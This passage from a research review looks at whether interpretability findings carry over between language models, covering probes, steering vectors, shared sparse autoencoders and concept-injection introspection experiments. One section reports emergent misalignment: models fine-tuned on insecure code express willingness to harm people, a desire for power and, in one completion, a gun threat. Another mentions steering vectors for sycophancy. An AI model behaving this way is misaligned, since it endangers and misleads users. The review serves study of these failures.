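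The same study reports that similarity between models falls sharply in the layers leading up to the answer. It splits each model at the first layer where a probe can predict better than chance whether the answer will be correct. The average CKA is 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. A drop that large would mean that findings about late layers rarely carry over to other models. But the study also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

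### Probes and steering vectors in another family

A high similarity score does not show whether a tool made for one model works in another. Sadeghi and Becker tested this with directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three general models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted linear maps between the hidden states of each pair of models on neutral text, without using any labels for the two concepts. If $M_{A\to B}$ maps model $A$'s hidden states to model $B$'s, a steering vector $\delta_A$ and a probe $w_A$ become

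$$\delta_B=M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A,\qquad w_B=M_{B\to A}^{\top}\,w_A$$

The steering vector is a change in the hidden state, so it goes forward through the map. The probe scores a hidden state. To use it on model $B$, one translates $B$'s hidden state into $A$'s coordinates and scores the result, which the second formula does in one step.

Transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. For example, if the model's own probe scores 0.97 and chance is 0.5, a transferred probe that keeps 85% scores about 0.90. Steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of their effect and did worse than the corresponding probe in 11 of 12 cases.

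The advantage of probes over steering is less firm than this suggests. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The receiving models' own probes were nearly perfect, which compresses differences near the top of the scale. On a scale that corrects for this, transferred probes kept 65 to 79% and beat steering in nine cases. The maps also fitted the texts about truth and sentiment less well than neutral text, so some of the loss may come from the maps rather than differences between the models.

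These figures still give a useful baseline. They suggest that the Llama 2 truthfulness classifier failed on Mistral mainly because the two models' coordinates differ. If a truthfulness probe from a general model keeps 85% of its performance in an unrelated code model, the 15% loss is not evidence of specialization, because general models differ from one another by about as much.

Within each model, the best direction for a probe differed from the best direction for steering. For truthfulness, steering along the probe direction had 21 to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference between the average hidden states for true and false answers. This comparison used steering strengths that had the same side effects on unrelated text.

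Usama and Chang also trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. The probes were right 66% of the time on other models, about three points better than always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probes relied on changed only 5.5% of answers. They conclude that models share this information but barely use it, though the models may use it along other directions that the probes did not find.

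### One set of features for several models

Each model usually needs its own sparse autoencoder. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, matched features across these autoencoders by how strongly their activations correlated on the same text. Typically only 10 to 30% of the pairs passed their filters, but the remaining features had similar geometry, especially in middle layers. In two small Pythia models, the features for emotion words scored 0.83 for similarity, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. They compared only models with the same tokenizer, and say it is an open question whether the result extends to domain-specialized models.

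Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, instead trained one dictionary for four general models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Every model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500, say, should stand for the same concept in all of them. To choose the active features for a piece of text, the method adds up the models' feature activations after scaling them to the same length:

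$$I=\mathrm{TopK}_k\left(\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m\rVert}\right)$$

Here $a_m$ is the list of feature activations from model $m$, and $I$ is the set of the $k$ features with the highest totals. The scaling keeps a model with large activations from dominating the selection. In half of the training steps, the selection uses only one randomly chosen model's activations, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is available.

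The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variance in the hidden states as separate autoencoders did. Its features' activations also correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of features matched after separate training. Some of this agreement comes from the training objective, which rewards features from one model that help reconstruct another's hidden states. Average correlations between models were only 0.52 for scores of what activates a feature and 0.48 for scores of how it affects the output, neither of which the training directly rewards.

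Independently trained models can share features for general concepts. Ognev and colleagues searched for features that responded to a chosen concept in all four models, and found them for both positive and negative evaluation. Most candidates failed this test, often because they responded to a related topic instead of the concept itself.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, connected general models through a shared space, giving each model one linear map into it and one out. They built the space from four models and then attached OLMo 2 7B without changing the space. Probes trained on the first four models averaged 0.966 on those models and 0.959 on OLMo, where chance is 0.5.

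Some of the nine probe tasks were easy because the two kinds of text came from different sources. The toxic examples, for instance, were online comments, while the harmless ones were news items. The emotion task is more informative because its angry and joyful texts came from a single dataset. The shared probe scored 0.807 to 0.888 on this task for the first four models and 0.863 for OLMo.

Kim and colleagues had first excluded five of nine candidate models, including Gemma 3 4B, because they failed a test of whether a linear map could match their hidden states to those of a Llama model. The good results therefore describe models selected for compatibility. But failing the test does not establish that a model lacks the shared concepts, because *SharedSAE* includes a 1B Gemma 3 model and the linear maps of Sadeghi and Becker worked fairly well for the 12B version.

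Crosscoders can also compare unrelated models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the crosscoder's dictionary for features found only in Llama 3.1 8B, part for features found only in Qwen3 8B, and the rest for features found in both. They used the shared part to translate steering vectors for three kinds of behaviour from Llama to Qwen. The vector for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, had a very similar effect in both models.

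The reserved parts contained a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that the other model may still have the concept, even though it has no direct linear counterpart of that direction. Most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The number of reserved features is also chosen before training, here 5% of the dictionary, so it cannot measure how different two models are. The same would apply when comparing a code model with an unrelated general model.

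Wilam's two code models are the only domain-specialized models in these studies. The next closest is a Qwen3 model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which Jiralerspong and Bricken compared with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. *SharedSAE* would allow a direct test of the effect of specialization, because researchers can add new models while keeping its dictionary fixed. They could add a small general model and its code-trained descendant, then check whether the features for positive and negative evaluation work equally well in both.

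### Which findings carry over best

Among claims about a model's representations, the claim that it encodes a concept carries over best to other models. With a suitable map between models' representations, probes for truth, sentiment and emotion work across several model families. There are exceptions, even within a family. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) describes a probe signal related to the quality of a model's predictions. On Wikipedia text, the signal's partial correlation was 0.286 in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.091 in the 3-billion-parameter version. The signal was also weak in the larger model on web text, so the paper attributes the difference to the model rather than the kind of text.

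Claims about where a concept is represented carry over between models less well, though they carry over better when they give relative depth rather than a layer number. Sadeghi and Becker used a layer about 44% of the way through each model. When they tried ten depths, the probes' average performance at this layer was within 0.004 of the best in all three families. However, good probe performance at the same relative depth does not mean that the models process the concept there. Wilam's probes worked at every layer of Qwen2.5-Coder, but the effects of switching off neurons were concentrated in a few layers.

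The way a model uses a concept carries over least reliably between models. Kim and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token from the middle of one model, translated it, and used another model's upper layers to finish the prediction. The next token matched the second model's usual prediction in 72 to 88% of cases, although the two models normally agreed in only 59 to 67%. The test is biased toward the second model's prediction because the hidden states for all earlier tokens were its own. Still, when the prompt was a question about which AI model was writing, Qwen answered "Qwen" after receiving a hidden state from Llama.

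Cárdenas Piepereit found a similar gap between matching hidden states and using them. For three pairs of models, a learned map identified the right question among 20 in 45 to 50% of cases. But inserting the translated hidden states into the second model as it generated text had a detectable effect in only one pair, where the output pointed to the right question in 7 of 30 trials.

If a code model processes fear at a different layer or with a different circuit than an unrelated general model, the difference may therefore be no larger than that between two general models. It would be stronger evidence that specialization had an effect if no probe could find fear in the code model, provided the same probes found it in general models of similar size.

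## Two findings about general behaviour tested on several models

Models from different families often encode the same general concepts but use them differently. A claim about how language models in general use concepts is therefore risky if it rests on one model, especially a specialized one. Researchers have tested two such claims on several models. The first is that a language model can report a concept that someone has added to its hidden states. One of the main studies of this claim used a code model. The second is that training a model to write insecure code makes it behave harmfully on subjects unrelated to code.

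### Injecting a concept and asking about it

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They chose it because it performs well for an open model and is small enough for many experiments, not because it specializes in code. They made steering vectors for nine concepts: cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music. For cats, they compared the model's hidden states after a request to talk about cats with those after a request to talk about anything, and used the main direction of difference as the vector. When they added this vector while the model was writing, the model began to talk about cats.

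In the experiment, the first message tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its neural activity. A fixed, nearly empty reply follows. While the model processes this text, the researchers add one of the vectors to layers 21 to 42 of the model's 64. They then remove the vector and ask whether the model detects an injected thought. A transformer stores intermediate vectors, called keys and values, for every token it has read and uses them when processing later tokens. The text is the same with and without an injection, so any difference in the answer has to come from these stored vectors.

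Pearson-Vogel and colleagues began the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word was *yes*. With the basic prompt, the injection raised this probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. They then added a document to the first message. The document explains how information can pass from earlier tokens to later ones and includes the abstract of a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude models sometimes reported injected concepts. With this document, the injection raised the probability of *yes* from 0.8% to 39.9%.

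The injection did not simply push the model towards *yes*. Answers to plain factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, moved by less than 0.2 points. Random vectors of the same length raised the probability of *yes* by 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors. But answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, so part of the effect may come from general uncertainty.

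To compare prompts, the study uses balanced accuracy,

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\big[P(\text{yes}\mid\text{injection})+P(\text{no}\mid\text{no injection})\big]$$

which is 50% for a model that ignores the injection. The explanatory document gives (39.9 + 99.2)/2, or about 69.6%. But the best of the 24 prompts did not explain the mechanism at all. It asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and filled the space of the document with meaningless Latin, and accuracy was 84%. The explanation therefore helps with one way of asking the question, but a model can do as well or better without it.

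### Why the model answers "programming"

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tested whether the model could pick the injected concept from a numbered list. They shuffled the list between trials and used the logit lens to read the probability of each digit at layer 62. With the prompt that worked best for this task, the model identified programming 99.9% of the time, death 89% and truth 86%, but never cats or bread.

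The model's training is a doubtful explanation for this. Code made up 70% of the stage that turned Qwen2.5 into Qwen2.5-Coder, so the model might represent programming especially clearly, while cats and bread matter little in code. But death and truth are not programming concepts either, and the results for the main prompt, which produced the 39.9% figure, raise further doubts. The table shows how often the model gave each answer when that answer was correct and when it was wrong. The second column is calculated from the published averages.

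| Answer | When this concept was the injected one (%) | When another concept was (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7 | 35.9 |
| Truth | 95.6 | 24.1 |
| Love | 38.9 | 0.6 |
| Music | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| Fear | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| Death | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Creativity | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Cats | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Bread | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The model answered "programming" more than a third of the time when the researchers had injected another concept, so the near-perfect score for programming partly reflects a preference for that answer. Love scored much lower but is better evidence that the model can distinguish concepts, because the model rarely answered "love" wrongly. The score for death fell from 89% to 5.9% when the prompt changed, and "death" was a more common answer when the researchers had injected something else. A fixed property of how the model encodes death could not explain that drop by itself.

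The preference for "programming" may come from code training or from the prompt's discussion of neural networks and research. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier vgel.me blog post about the same model, found that an injection mostly raised the probability of words related to the experiment, such as "inject", "concept" and "thought". Some of the words seemed to come from the explanatory document.

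In the blog post's tests with the explanatory document, injecting "cat" into the code model raised the probability of *yes* from 0.8% to 53.1%, and injecting "bread" raised it to 20.2%. Both vectors also made the model talk about their concepts when applied directly. The low scores for cats and bread therefore do not show that the model lacks these concepts. It encodes cats in a form that affects its output, but does not use this information to choose the right number from a list.

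Large differences between concepts also occur in general models. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) divides concepts into those that models report well and those they report badly. Gemma 3 12B gave the correct position for 83.7% of injections in the first group and 18.3% in the second. The figures were 69.3% and 21.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 48.3% and 1.7% for Qwen3-4B. Uneven accuracy across concepts is therefore not a sign of specialization. Higher accuracy on concepts from the model's own field could be one, but testing for that requires trying the same concepts in a comparable general model.

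### Two larger general models

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the main experiments on two general models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with three versions of each vector instead of ten. The table compares the results. Mutual information measures how much the model's choice from the list reveals about the injected concept:

$$I=\sum_{i,j}P(i,j)\log_2\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

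Here $P(i,j)$ is the probability that the injected concept is $i$ and the answer is $j$. The value is 0 if the answer is independent of the concept and $\log_2 9$, about 3.17 bits, if the answer always identifies it.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a document (%) | 50.1 | 55 | 75.2 |
| Accuracy with the explanatory document (%) | 69.6 | 88.6 | 37.9 |
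| Highest mutual information (bits) | 1.66 | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| Correlation of detection with identification, across prompts | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

With a suitable prompt, an injection changes all three models' answers even after the researchers have removed the vector, and each model's choice from the list carries some information about which concept they injected. In all three, the signal is also stronger shortly before the last layers than in the output. In the coder model, the probability of *yes* comes close to 100% around layer 60 and then drops sharply, so a researcher who looked only at the model's answers would miss most of the effect.

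The benefit of explaining the mechanism does not carry over to the other models. In Llama, the explanatory document raised the probability of a false *yes* to 97%. The accuracy of 37.9% implies that the probability of *yes* was about 73% with an injection, so the injection made *yes* less likely. The document did help Qwen2.5-72B, but so did every other document, including one about gardening, with accuracies of 79 to 94%. The coder model was the only one in which the explanation helped noticeably more than the other documents when the prompt described the injection correctly.

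The link between detection and identification also does not generalize. In the coder model, prompts that made *yes* more likely after an injection also tended to make the choice from the list more informative, which could mean that detection and identification depend on the same ability. But neither larger model showed a significant correlation, and even in the coder model, identification was best with a prompt for which detection was at chance.

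*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested nine models from seven laboratories and limits its conclusions to those models. The same caution applies to these results, because one document helped two models and misled the third.

### The missing comparison

Comparing these three models cannot isolate the effect of code training. Qwen2.5-72B has more than twice as many parameters as the coder model, 80 layers instead of 64, and different post-training. Llama belongs to a different model family. The researchers also had to choose a separate injection strength for each model: 20 for the coder model, 10 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2.5 for Llama. The coder model's higher mutual information might therefore result from its training, its size, the injection strength or the choice of prompts.

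The closest control would be Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same size and architecture, nearly the same vocabulary, and descends from the same general base model. This comparison would not isolate code pretraining, because the two models also differ in post-training. Comparing their base models would avoid this problem, but those might not show the effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite work on Gemma 3 27B in which the ability to detect injections appeared only after post-training.

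A personal blog post, *Same size, different mind*, compares the two 32B instruct models in a simpler experiment, with the vector still active while the model answers. The coder model named the injected concept in 5 of 216 trials and the general model in none. If both models were equally likely to succeed, all five successes would come from the same model about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a difference. Both models scored zero at an earlier, weaker injection strength.

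The general model affirmed an injected thought in 47% of trials with an injection and in none without one, but it never named the concept correctly. The post suggests two possible explanations. Code training may make concepts easier to read from the hidden states, which would be a difference in what the models encode or in what form. Or chat training may teach the general model to deny having thoughts, which would be a difference in how the models use what they encode. The denial explanation fits Qwen2.5-Coder's code-heavy post-training, but it does not easily explain why the general model answers *yes* so often and then names the wrong concept. Applying the logit lens to the general model, as the post proposes, would help decide between the two explanations.

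### Whether this is introspection

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues define introspection as an accurate report about an internal state that depends causally on that state and that an outsider could not make from the text alone. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) use a stricter definition, which requires the report to come from a representation about other representations, such as "my normal state has changed". A simple program that printed a warning whenever a hidden-state vector was unusually long would detect many injections without monitoring its own states in this sense.

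They also point out that in the usual experiment, "someone has changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. To separate the two, they added trials with no injection but with a prompt telling the model that it is obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B could distinguish injections from ordinary trials, but they often classified the obsession prompts as injections too. When the researchers added "manipulation of the text" as a third possible answer, neither model reliably distinguished the two kinds of manipulation. These results fit a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

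Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that changing the prompt also changes a model's hidden states, so a model might have access to those states and still mistake the source of the change. They have not tested whether the signal in the coder model distinguishes prompt changes from direct changes to the hidden states. They also say that their results do not establish the stronger kind of introspection, so the dispute is partly about what "introspection" should mean.

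Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection, whereas Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured an accuracy of 88.6% for the same model. Pearson-Vogel's group attributes the difference to the prompt, because it also found weak detection without a document. Changing the prompt can therefore alter the result for a single general model by more than the gap between the coder model and Qwen2.5-72B.

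Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that something has happened but cannot identify what. They injected 821 concepts into two large general models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%. About three quarters of its specific wrong guesses were "apple". When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the injected concept much less often for injections at later layers.

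The "apple" result suggests another explanation for the coder model's preference for "programming". A general model can also have a default answer that it gives when it detects something but cannot identify it. Training on code may well influence which answer that is, but the preference would then reflect how the model guesses, not how clearly it represents programming.

A favourite answer cannot fully explain the results, though. The choice from the list carried at least 0.52 bits of information about which concept was injected with each of the 24 prompts, while a general signal that something was unusual would carry none. Lederman and Mahowald object that such results show only that the effects of the injection persist, not that the model recognizes them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Persistence is still informative about general concepts, because it shows that the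 coder model, whose added training stage was mostly code, encodes love and truth in a form that later layers can use to pick the matching number, whether or not this amounts to introspection.

### Broad misalignment from insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, to write code with security flaws. Its answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire for power, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then applied the same kind of fine-tuning to 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters.

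The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, using LoRA and 5,400 examples. Each copy then completed 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. One secure copy continued with "end the friendship", while the insecure copy of the same model described a threat with a gun. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. Because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less aligned, the researchers measured the effect of the insecure code as the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's.

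Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant effect in both training runs. Three other models showed one in a single run, and six showed none in either. The last model has results for only one run, which showed no significant effect. The table lists the five affected models and one related model for comparison, with asterisks marking significant differences.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | First run | Second run |
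|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Larger models tended to show a larger effect, with a correlation of 0.67 when GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate, is included. The correlation is based on 13 models and depends on the few with at least 200 billion parameters. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version have the same number of parameters but differ in how consistent the effect is. For DeepSeek, the post-trained model was more affected than the base model, while for Qwen3-30B the base model was more affected. With only two runs per model, these differences could be partly due to chance.

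Initial alignment was the other predictor. Models that were more aligned at the start lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). But initial alignment did not predict the gap between the insecure and secure copies (−0.15), which is how Schreiber and Goldstein define emergent misalignment. Well-aligned models may lose more from any fine-tuning simply because they have more alignment to lose.

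The result also depends on the length of training and on the data. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding task after 8 of 40 steps but showed no significant misalignment at that point. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all of them became significantly misaligned, though some of the test sentences concern safety and harm, which overlap with the subject of that advice. The figure of two in twelve therefore applies to insecure code under one training recipe and is not a general rate at which narrow fine-tuning makes models harmful.

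None of the 12 models specializes in code, so the study cannot show whether code pretraining makes a model more or less susceptible to emergent misalignment. Results from other studies that Schreiber and Goldstein cite are mixed. One group greatly reduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which implies that this code model had shown it despite having far fewer than 200 billion parameters. Another group found no misalignment from insecure code in Qwen3-32B, a general model of about the same size. But the first group also treated the problem in Mistral-Small-24B, an even smaller general model, so the difference between the two Qwen models is only weak evidence that code models are more susceptible.

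The choice of test questions may matter as much as the choice of model. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions selected afterwards for interesting behaviour, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. A code model that looks susceptible on the eight questions might not pass the stricter test, which requires a significant gap in two runs.

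Pretraining may affect emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's hidden states on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict its alignment scores afterwards. This worked with hidden states from either the pretrained model or the instruct model. If code pretraining changes how a model represents questions about harm or power, it could also change which answers become misaligned.

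## How to choose a subject model

Researchers often test one or two models and present the result as a fact about language models in general, but the result may not hold for other models. In the introspection experiments, for example, a document explaining the mechanism helped Qwen2.5-Coder but misled a general Llama model. Researchers can reduce the risk by deciding in advance which models a claim should cover and testing more than one of them.

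### What it means for a mechanism to generalize

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that mechanistic interpretability has no theory of when a mechanism in one model should also exist in another. A model's architecture, starting weights and training data can each affect its mechanisms. Nobody knows what a representative sample of language models would look like, and the models available today don't form one, since developers built most of them for particular commercial or research purposes.

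It is also unclear what counts as the same mechanism in two models. Attention heads within a layer have no natural order, so even if the models share an architecture and training data, there is no reason for head 5 of layer 3 to do the same job in both. Trott therefore proposes five "axes of correspondence", or ways in which two mechanisms can match. The table applies them to fear.

| Axis | Example of a claim about two models |
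|---|---|
| Functional | Both have components that respond to fearful text |
| Positional | The components sit about two thirds of the way through both models |
| Developmental | The components appear after a similar amount of training |
| Relational | The components exchange information with the same kinds of other components |
| Configurational | Fear lies closer to anxiety than to pride in both models |

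In Trott's view, only a functional match is necessary to call two mechanisms the same, but each further match strengthens the case. The axes also allow more precise claims. Wilam's comparison of two code models, for instance, supports the claim that they represent the same things, but not that they do so in the same places.

Trott argues that even if automated tools soon make it easy to examine every new model directly, researchers would still need a way to describe how the resulting circuits agree and differ. This is a reply to the objection that such tools would remove the need to generalize from a few models.

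### The same network trained again

The easiest test of generalization is to train the same network twice with different random seeds, which give it different starting weights. Trott did this test with "1-back" heads, which attend mainly to the token just before the current one. If $a_i$ is the share of its attention that a head directs from token $i$ to the token before it, the head's score for a sentence of $n$ tokens is

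$$\frac{a_2+a_3+\dots+a_n}{n-1}$$

For example, a head that gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention to the preceding token in a four-token sentence scores 0.8.

Trott measured this in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine seeds per size and 16 training checkpoints. In all four sizes, 1-back attention (attention to the preceding token) rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. The curves for the strongest head had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their 1-back attention rose more steeply and peaked higher.

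The position of the heads was less consistent. In the 14M model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and their relative depth matched poorly across models of different sizes.

The very high correlations overstate the agreement on timing, because any two curves that start low and rise will correlate strongly. The timing is also measured coarsely, since few of the checkpoints came after step 1,000. Trott looked only at where the heads attend, not at what they contribute to predictions. The variation in layer is therefore the more useful result for choosing a model. If a simple head can change layers between training runs of the same small network, a researcher has little reason to expect a fear direction at exactly the same layer in an unrelated model.

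In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) repeated a more complex analysis across Pythia models with different seeds and sizes. They studied how the models interpret ambiguous words, such as *lamb* in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each model, they tested how well the distances between a word's hidden states in different sentences predicted people's ratings of how related its meanings were. They also looked for attention heads that attend from *lamb* back to *marinated* or *friendly*.

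In all nine seeds of the 14M model, this attention changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head with the strongest attention was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest, so a claim about the layer would have failed for about half of them.

Model size affected what the heads did. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two main heads in the 14M model attended to *of* instead of *friendly*. Several heads in the 410M model still attended to the right word, and some did so whether it was a noun or a verb. Switching off the main heads clearly hurt the 14M model but had only a tiny average effect on the 410M model, perhaps because other heads did the same thing. The researchers did not repeat the 410M analysis across seeds, so some of this difference could be due to chance.

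Broader measures can be more stable. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used CKA to compare every pair of layers in a model, for each of three seeds. The resulting patterns correlated above 0.99 between seeds, with or without an early training stage on formal logic. This does not contradict the Pythia results, because the pattern can stay the same even if an individual head moves to the next layer.

### A narrow range of models

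Training with different random seeds produces only a small part of the variation between models. Sharkey and colleagues warn that most mechanistic interpretability research has used just three broad families: convolutional image models, BERT-type text models and GPT-type text models. Most of these studies examine transformers, so they usually cannot separate general properties of neural networks from properties of that architecture.

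*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later review, reports that researchers have adapted steering vectors and other methods to state-space models, an alternative to transformers, with varying success. Findings about transformers may still not hold for state-space models, since a steering method could work in both architectures even if they represent fear quite differently.

Even among transformers, a claim that one attention head controls a behaviour may depend on the attention design. Usama and Chang found that intervening on the most influential head changed 43 to 63% of answers in models where each head has its own keys and values. It changed 20% in models where groups of heads share keys and values, a design many newer models use.

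### The case for and against specialized models

A specialized model can perform well while being small enough for researchers to work with, which matters if small general models lack the ability being studied. But a small general model can also perform well. In the study of ambiguous words, Pythia-410M, a general model, reached 92% of the 12-billion-parameter version's score with about 3% of its parameters.

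A more distinctive advantage of formal languages is that their grammar defines their constructs in advance. Wilam could therefore test a known list of Python constructs instead of choosing a few interesting examples. This advantage applies to programming concepts but not to emotions, because no grammar lists every emotion or defines the boundary between fear and anxiety. Wilam aims to develop methods on formal languages and eventually use them on natural language.

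Even among code models, one may not be representative of the others. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) searched for circuits that process Rust syntax. In one set-up, one component was enough in CodeLlama-7B and two in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B needed all 40 candidates. In another, DeepSeek-Coder needed only two components, while the other models needed all 12 candidates. The layers involved followed no common pattern across models.

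Unusual training data can also produce results that do not hold in other models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a well-known case from reinforcement learning. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Someone who tested only the Qwen model might have concluded that rewards hardly need to be correct.

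*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found substantial gains from incorrect rewards in Qwen3-8B, a general model, which points to a trait of the Qwen family. Comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B only with Llama could have led researchers to attribute the gains to specialization in mathematics instead. The Qwen models may have seen the test problems during training, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

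Post-training also made a difference. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), the instruct version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little from the same kind of training, so a result for "Qwen2.5-Math-7B" can depend on which of the two versions a researcher used. Such problems are harder to solve when a specialized model has no general-purpose counterpart or its developers say little about post-training.

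Fully open models make causes easier to investigate. Researchers can search public training data for copies of test problems or count passages about fear, and they can compare public checkpoints. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into the next stage. It trained both on identical answers with identical random rewards, in 16 paired runs. The later checkpoint gained more on average, and its results varied more. This links part of the effect to a short stretch of training, which would be impossible without public checkpoints.

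Even a model with public training data needs a matched model for comparison. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) compared emotion directions in Apertus-8B, whose training data are public, and Gemma-4-E4B. The strongest direction in each model tracked how pleasant people find an emotion, with peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83. In Gemma this correlation peaked at layer 16 of 42 and then fell sharply, while in Apertus it appeared only after the middle layers. The study could not explain this difference because the two models differ in architecture, training data and post-training.

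### A procedure

The following steps are meant for claims about general concepts, but most apply to other claims about mechanisms too.

1. State the population the claim is about, including the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. In 86 of 136 pairs, the circuit for one version worked on the other but not the reverse. A suitable population might be "general-purpose base models with about 7 billion parameters, reading English stories".

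2. Choose the model by that claim. For a claim about Python loops, a code model is a natural choice. For a claim about fear in general models, start with a general model, unless the purpose is to study specialization or affordable general models lack the ability.

3. Add the nearest general sibling, then a model from another family. The sibling helps show whether a peculiarity comes from specialization. For example, Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, found that steering Qwen models towards an emotion also activated Chinese words with related meanings. If Qwen2.5-Coder did this, code training would be an unlikely cause. The second family shows whether a result is peculiar to Qwen.

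4. Match the post-training, which in practice usually means comparing base models.

5. Repeat the experiment across seeds where possible. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of training on artificial symbol sequences before ordinary text. Across three seeds, average benchmark scores rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, while the baseline itself varied by 1.6 points. A single run could have suggested that the extra stage either harmed or improved grammar.

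6. Report the full model name, including the size, the version and whether it is a base or instruct model. "DeepSeek-Coder" is not enough, because only some versions descend from a general model. The numerical precision used to run the model belongs in the report too.

### A worked design for fear

A researcher claiming that general-purpose models encode fear along a direction that also affects their output could cite *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). In it, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues found such directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic. For each emotion, they had the model write 1,200 stories about a character who feels it, then averaged the hidden states from the 50th token onward. They subtracted the average over all emotions and removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text. The resulting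 vector for "afraid" favoured words such as *panic* and *terror*. Steering with other emotion vectors, such as "blissful" and "hostile", changed which activities the model preferred.

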